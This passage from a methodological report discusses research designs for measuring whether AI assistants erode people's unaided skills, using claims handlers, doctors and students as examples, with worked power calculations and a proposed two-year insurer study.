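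A test given right after the AI is taken away may measure annoyance or surprise as well as lost learning. Fan cites a study with a longer delay, Barcaui (2025), in which 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

The control group in a study can use AI too. Ru describes an experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) in which 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied a text with a language model, by taking notes, or with both. Three days later, the two groups that had taken notes understood and remembered more than the group that had used only the model. For an insurer that has already adopted AI, comparing two ways of using it is more practical than comparing AI with no AI.

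If an employer won't bar anyone from using AI, researchers can randomly encourage some people to use it more. Wu and colleagues did this by varying the price of help, and participants made more requests when it was cheap. Suppose an on-screen reminder raises claims handlers' use of the assistant from 40 to 60 per cent of claims, and a year later their unaided scores are 1 point lower than those of handlers who saw no reminder. If the effect is proportional to use, going from no use to full use would lower scores by 5 points. This estimate assumes that the reminder affects skill only by changing how much people use the assistant. Detecting a 1-point difference also takes about 25 times as many people as detecting a 5-point one.

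### Crossover designs

In a crossover study, everyone works both with and without AI, in an order that researchers randomise. Each person is compared with themselves, so differences in natural ability can't distort the result. This design works well for measuring how much AI helps while people are using it.

A crossover design, in which each person spends one period with AI and one without, works badly when using AI changes how well people perform alone. Suppose claims handlers get 80 claims in 100 right alone and 90 with an AI assistant, and a month with the assistant lowers their unaided score by 4 points. Handlers who have it in the first month score 90 and then 76. Those who have it in the second month score 80 and then 90. The average is 90 with AI and 78 without, so AI appears to add 12 points when it really adds 10. The extra 2 points come from the first group's loss of skill, which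 lowers the average without AI.

In drug trials, researchers leave a gap between the two periods so that the first treatment can wear off. A gap doesn't help here, because a lasting loss would remain and a temporary one would fade before the study could measure it. A better design adds a group that works without AI in both months. Comparing that group's second-month score with the 76 from the group that used AI first would reveal the 4-point loss, because both groups would be working unaided at the same time.

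Trattner reports a crossover problem in his team's study, in which people checked health claims with AI on the first four items and without it on the last four. Accuracy fell from 88.6 to 69.2 per cent in one group and from 92.1 to 64.3 per cent in another. The results can't show how much of each fall came from losing the AI, because everyone lost it at the same point and may also have been tired by then.

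### Staggered rollout across teams

Many firms introduce software one team at a time, and they can turn the rollout into a study at no extra cost by choosing the order at random. Suppose four teams start using an assistant at months 0, 4, 8 and 12. Just before month 12, the first team has used it for nearly a year and the last has not used it at all. Comparing the teams cancels out anything that affects all four, such as a wet winter with many burst pipes. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison.

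The comparison is weaker if people choose when to start using AI. Trattner cites a study by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. Short experiments cannot show this long-run pattern. However, already struggling students may have been more likely to turn to AI, and the result assumes that, without AI, adopters' scores would have changed in the same way as those of students who had not yet started.

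Researchers also lose their control group when a company gives the AI tool to everyone, which can happen very quickly. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer-service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard chats, while the others handled every chat themselves. The day after the experiment ended, Alibaba gave the agent to everyone.

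In the experiment, the agent took on less than a tenth of all chats and workers in both groups handled the rest without it, so researchers could compare the two groups' unaided work. Other employers could copy this design. But workers with the agent paid more attention to their unaided chats, switching away less often and for less time, because they had less other work to do. An improvement on these chats could therefore hide a loss of skill. Seventeen days is also far too short to expect a loss. In the practice-and-decay model, handing over a tenth of the work lowers skill only from 0.83 to 0.82, even in the long run.

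### Outages and faults

AI outages are useful for studying how people work without AI, because nobody can volunteer or prepare for them. Researchers can compare the work staff do during an outage with the work they did before they had the assistant, and with the work of staff whose vendor stayed online. The customer-support agents who remained faster during outages are the best example so far.

People's behaviour during an outage may not reflect their ability, though. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) mention this outage in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* but did not measure anyone's work during it. Instead, they asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary.

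The participants put off tasks until the four days were over, gave some up and lowered their standards. One decided that emails to a professor didn't need perfect English. Oh and colleagues conclude that such gaps show how people had arranged their work around AI, and should not be read as lost skill. But all ten participants said that using AI had held back their skills. An insurer studying an outage would have to count the claims its handlers postponed, since these are likely to be the difficult ones. Outages are more informative in customer support, because agents can't postpone a customer waiting in a chat.

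When a fault makes a system give wrong advice, researchers can study how people respond, as they did at the child-welfare hotline. But they knew what the hotline's scores should have been only because they could recalculate them. If a language model wrote misleading summaries for a week, researchers would have no correct summaries for comparison unless someone had kept the files and experts wrote new summaries from them.

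### Seeded-error audits

An employer can plant errors in the AI's recommendations instead of waiting for a fault. Suppose an insurer has forty handlers who each review 60 recommendations a day, and it plants an error in one of every 200. Each handler will meet a planted error every three or four days, and after 40 working days the department will have met about 480. That is enough to estimate what share of errors the department catches, but too few to judge individuals, because a handler who caught 9 of her 12 could have a long-run catch rate anywhere from about 47 to 91 per cent.

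An insurer's employee who misses an error in an AI recommendation may not have looked for it, or may not have been able to recognise it. To tell these apart, the insurer can give her a closely similar file without any recommendation. If she gets that one right, her skill is intact and she relied on the AI too much. If she gets it wrong too, telling her to pay more attention won't help.

Trattner recommends varying the correctness of the advice independently of the difficulty of the case. Otherwise, auditors may plant errors in easy files, where errors are easiest to invent, and overestimate how many of them reviewers catch. Planting errors too often also makes reviewers more alert than they would be in normal work.

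### Long panels

Fan's main proposal is a study that links how each person uses AI to how well they later perform without it. Participants would agree to share their AI conversations and take tests at the start, soon after working with AI and again later, including problems of a new kind. The study could show whether people who delegate more end up with less skill, how any loss grows with use and who is most affected.

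On its own, it could not show that delegation was the cause, because weaker handlers may delegate more. Measuring *K*₀ removes part of this problem, but handlers could still differ in other ways, such as motivation. Fan therefore suggests randomising the assistant's default settings for some participants.

Ordinary records are a poor substitute for matched tests. Fan analysed data on 181 university students and found that they scored much higher on assignments, for which they could use AI, than in supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and importance, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

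Measuring *A* is also difficult. Researchers need evidence of who set the criteria, who decided to stop and who made the final judgement. Ru points out that counting how often someone uses AI is not enough, because two people can each ask ten questions and delegate very different things. Repeatedly interrupting people to ask may change how they think, so Ru suggests asking rarely and replaying a recording of the work afterwards for participants to explain what they were doing.

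A study with thousands of participants would need software to classify the conversations, and classification errors would make differences in skill harder to detect. When Fan tried to sort descriptions of work tasks by their leading verbs, the results agreed only moderately with human coders, although the coders agreed well with one another. If half of a panel delegate heavily and half lightly, and the software puts 20 per cent of each group in the wrong one, the measured difference in skill between the groups shrinks to 60 per cent of the true difference. The study then needs 2.8 times as many people to detect it.

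### Does checking with AI teach people to check alone?

Trattner's protocol tests whether people who have verified information with AI can later verify new information without it. It concerns factual claims of the kind that circulate online, but it would suit any work that consists largely of checking. After a baseline test, researchers randomly assign participants to one of four kinds of practice:

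- Answer-first AI gives its verdict and explanation before the participant judges.
- Evidence-first AI shows evidence and asks for a judgement, then gives the same verdict and explanation.
- In active practice, participants check similar claims without AI.
- The last group spends the same time on something unrelated.

Next, participants in the AI groups judge new claims with the AI switched on or off at random. Between 7 and 14 days later, everyone judges more claims without it. These claims should vary in how closely they resemble the practice ones. For an insurance handler who practised on burst pipes, another burst pipe would be the easiest test, storm damage to a roof a harder one and a car accident the hardest.

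The protocol produces two results that are easy to confuse. The "epistemic transfer effect" is the difference in later unaided accuracy between an AI group and a named comparison group. The "tool-removal cost" is how much more accurate people are with the AI on than off, straight after practice. A high tool-removal cost doesn't mean anyone has lost skill, since a very good AI produces one even if people's own ability has grown.

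Trattner gives a hypothetical case in which later accuracy is 70 per cent after AI practice, 70 per cent after active practice and 60 per cent after no extra practice. AI practice therefore improves accuracy by 10 percentage points over no extra practice, and by as much as practising alone does. A study would need both comparison groups to show both results. Trattner also describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (2026), in which accuracy on new items judged just after AI use declined over the weeks. The study had no long-term group without AI, so something other than AI use could have caused the decline.

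His team's own study shows how hard it is to get a clear answer. The team assigned 552 American adults to practise with answer-first AI, evidence-first AI or sources alone, and 474 returned after a median of eight days. People who had practised with evidence-first AI had 21 per cent lower odds of a right answer than those who had used answer-first AI, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). A non-significant result doesn't show that the two were equally good. To show that, researchers must decide beforehand how small a difference would be unimportant, and then find that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within that margin. Trattner's team set the margin at 5 percentage points, and the result was inconclusive.

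### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether AI causes a fall in adenoma detection as large as the one in Poland, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. They want 80 per cent power, meaning that they would detect a real fall of that size four times in five. For two groups of separate procedures, the number needed in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

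With *p*₁ = 0.284 and *p*₂ = 0.224, this gives about 820 procedures per arm.

But skill is a trait of the doctor, so researchers have to randomise doctors rather than procedures. Outcomes of procedures by the same doctor tend to be similar, so they provide less information than outcomes of the same number of procedures by different doctors. The intracluster correlation, *ρ*, is the share of all variation in outcomes that comes from differences between doctors. If each doctor performs *m* procedures, the study needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many procedures as one that randomises each procedure separately.

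| Assumptions | Procedures per arm | Doctors per arm |
|---|---|---|
| All procedures independent | 820 | – |
| 40 per doctor, *ρ* = 0.02 | 1,460 | 37 |
| 40 per doctor, *ρ* = 0.05 | 2,430 | 61 |
| 200 per doctor, *ρ* = 0.02 | 4,100 | 21 |

The value of 0.02 is an assumption. It implies that doctors' true detection rates have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. At that value, no number of procedures can make up for having fewer than 17 doctors per arm. The Polish study had 19 doctors in total, and the Norwegian one had 13.

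Differences between classes or teams can also affect a study's results. Ru cites an eight-week study by Chen (2026) in which students who delegated more of their reasoning to AI did worse on later work without it. Chen assigned whole classes to different conditions, and there were only six, so one good teacher could have affected the result.

Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, although trials have found effects of about 0.4. In everyday use, the measured association is weaker because some people barely use the AI while others use it constantly, and because software misclassifies some of what they do. A simple comparison of two equal groups needs about 15.7 divided by the square of the effect in each group, or roughly 100 people per group for an effect of 0.4, 390 for 0.2 and 1,570 for 0.1. Allowing for dropout and for the grouping of people in classes or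 teams brings the total into the thousands.

An insurer with forty handlers could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. If it found no difference, it would have learned very little, so firms of that size would need to pool their data.

### Changing models and hidden use

Over two years, a vendor may replace its model several times, so people in a study may use several different assistants. Studying the policy of using whatever version is current is more useful than freezing one version, which would produce results about software that nobody uses any more. Researchers should archive each version's instructions, answers and error rate, as Trattner recommends, and run every version on the same set of files before the vendor withdraws it. If participants' scores fall after an update, researchers can use the archive to check whether the assistant had become more accurate,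 more persuasive or neither.

People in the control group may also use AI secretly, as 35 per cent did in a pilot by Shen and Tamkin. If that share of controls used it as much as the AI group, the measured effect would shrink to 65 per cent of its true size, and the study would need about 2.4 times as many people to detect it. Supervising the tests doesn't prevent secret AI use in the months before them. Researchers can ask people in confidence what they used and report how far the answers can be trusted. They should not drop the controls who admit to using AI, because those who remain would no longer be comparable with the AI group.

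### People who refuse to work without AI

A study also fails if people won't give up AI, a problem that undermined METR's second experiment with software developers (METR, 2026). The first, in early 2025, found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The second began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

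An increasing share of developers declined to take part in METR's study because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

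With AI, tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time for developers from the first experiment (95 per cent confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and 4 per cent less for new recruits (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR believes the true gains were probably larger and calls the data very weak evidence of their size. If developers hold back tasks on which AI would save the most time, the measured average falls. Suppose AI saves 10 per cent of the time on half of all tasks and 50 per cent on the other half, an average of 30 per cent. If developers hold back half of the tasks in the second group, the average for the remaining tasks is about 23 per cent.

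A study that tests people's skills without AI may underestimate the harm, because those who refuse to take part may be the ones who have lost the most skill. One of Oh and colleagues' ten participants said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she didn't think she could do it without ChatGPT.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and randomising developers instead of tasks. Randomising developers would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but more people might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. Researchers who study skill have little choice but to randomise people, because switching AI off for one task doesn't undo what a person has learned or forgotten. They can at least recruit people who don't yet have the tool, and ask them for a few hours of unaided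 testing instead of weeks of unaided work.

### Fairness to customers and staff

If an AI tool helps patients or customers, taking it away for a study may harm them. Trattner advises against withholding it from real, high-stakes decisions in which people would normally be entitled to use it, and suggests using simulations and past cases instead. Rolling the tool out in random order is easier to defend when the employer couldn't supply everyone at once anyway. Researchers should also consider staff, since some participants in a study by Oh and colleagues felt anxious or worked overtime even though they had been told they could stop at any time. But giving everyone the tool untested is also risky, because it may erode skill.

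A manager could use records of how each person thinks, delegates and errs to choose whom to dismiss. Fan's safeguards were written for students but transfer easily to the workplace. Under them, participation is voluntary and refusing has no penalty, a research team holds the data and deletes it after a set time, and nobody uses the classifications for important decisions about individuals. People are less free to refuse when their employer asks, so an outside body or a union should probably hold the data.

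These safeguards also make the results more accurate. Workers in an earlier experiment followed an AI less when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it, so a study that managers could read would partly measure how people behave when watched.

### Recording a feedback loop

All these designs measure what AI does to people. To study co-evolution, researchers also have to observe what people do to the AI. Pedreschi and colleagues complain that existing data usually record what users chose, but not what the system had recommended to them beforehand. They call for three kinds of data from every round of the loop:

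- What was recommended: for an insurer, this includes the summary, the label and the list of options as well as the verdict.
- How people reacted: whether the handler accepted, edited or rejected each of these, and preferably what she thought before she saw them.
- How the system was retrained: which decisions went into the new version, and which of them people had made with the old version's advice.

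At a workplace, the last item should also cover new instructions, a changed threshold or a dropped second review. The insurer has most of the first two kinds of data in its own systems. The vendor may hold the third and not want to share it, so the insurer should ask for it in the contract.

Even complete records can't show what the assistant would have been like if staff had behaved differently. To find out, researchers need to compare two copies of the assistant. They could retrain one on the handlers' ordinary decisions and the other on decisions that experts had corrected, then run both on the same files.

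### A two-year study of claims handlers

Suppose several insurers agree to study 1,110 claims handlers in 111 teams of ten. The researchers test everyone before the assistant arrives and then randomly divide the teams among three arms:

- Ordinary access: the assistant supplies a summary, a label and a recommendation with every file.
- Protected practice: the same assistant stays hidden on a random fifth of claims until the handler has read the file and recorded her decision. It then checks that decision before the letter goes out.
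- Delayed access: handlers work without the assistant for 12 months and then get ordinary access.

The main result is the difference in unaided scores at month 12 between handlers with ordinary access and those with delayed access. The researchers want to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which would take 392 handlers per arm if their scores were independent. An intracluster correlation of 0.05 within teams raises this to 569. Adjusting for starting scores lowers it to about 290, if these have a correlation of 0.7 with later scores. If a fifth of handlers leave, each arm must start with about 363, or 37 full teams. A pilot study would have to check these assumptions.

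Everyone takes the tests again at months 6, 12, 18 and 24, under supervision and in paid working time, with different files each time. The audits of real work run throughout.

| | How to measure it | Evidence of harm | Evidence against harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 40 closed claims without AI, 8 of them unusual | Lower scores than with delayed access, especially on unusual claims | Scores equivalent to delayed access, or higher |
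| Judgement | 20 closed claims with AI advice, a quarter of it wrong | Less correct resistance, with no gain in correct switching | Both rates steady or better |
| Framing | Handlers state the question and options from the raw file, then again after seeing an AI label, which is sometimes wrong | Fewer find the decisive question, or more give it up for the wrong label | As many find it and keep it |
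| Authority | Errors planted in real recommendations, and a record of time per file and power to stop a payment | Handlers stop fewer errors before the letter would have gone out | They stop as many or more |

The delayed-access arm has no recommendations to audit in the first year, so the researchers compare the other two arms on authority. If handlers fail to correct planted errors, the record of how much time and power they had can help researchers tell whether they didn't notice the errors or had no means to act. The two offices' override rates could not distinguish between these explanations.

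After the test at month 12, a random fifth of the handlers with ordinary access work without the assistant for two weeks, with a colleague checking their claims, and then take another test. If they still score lower than the delayed-access arm, the case for a lasting loss of skill is much stronger.

The researchers analyse newcomers separately, and count a smaller rise in scores with ordinary access than with delayed access as evidence of harm.

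The handlers whose access was delayed provide a second test in the second year. If ordinary access lowered scores in the first year, their scores should start to fall after month 12. If their scores don't fall, something else may have caused the first result, such as a poor early version of the assistant. Protected practice continues for the full two years. If handlers in that group score higher unaided than those with ordinary access, that would show that regular practice preserves skill.

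Before the study begins, the insurers should publish how they will interpret the main result. They will count it as harm if the 95 per cent confidence interval lies wholly below zero, and as equivalence if the 90 per cent interval lies wholly within 0.2 standard deviations of zero. Any other result is unresolved, and the insurers should not describe it as reassuring. If AI has no effect, a study of this size has about a 75 per cent chance of establishing equivalence.

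To study the feedback loop, the researchers split the ordinary-access arm in half. Every six months, they retrain one half's assistant on that half's own decisions and the other's on decisions corrected by experts. They then test both versions on the same 500 closed claims. If the version trained on uncorrected decisions refuses more valid claims than the other, the handlers' decisions have changed the AI. If the handlers who use that version also begin to refuse more valid claims in their unaided tests, the AI has influenced them in turn. With about 185 handlers in each half, the study could detect only a fairly large effect on people, of about 0.28 standard deviations. It could detect much smaller differences between the two versions by running them on more claims.
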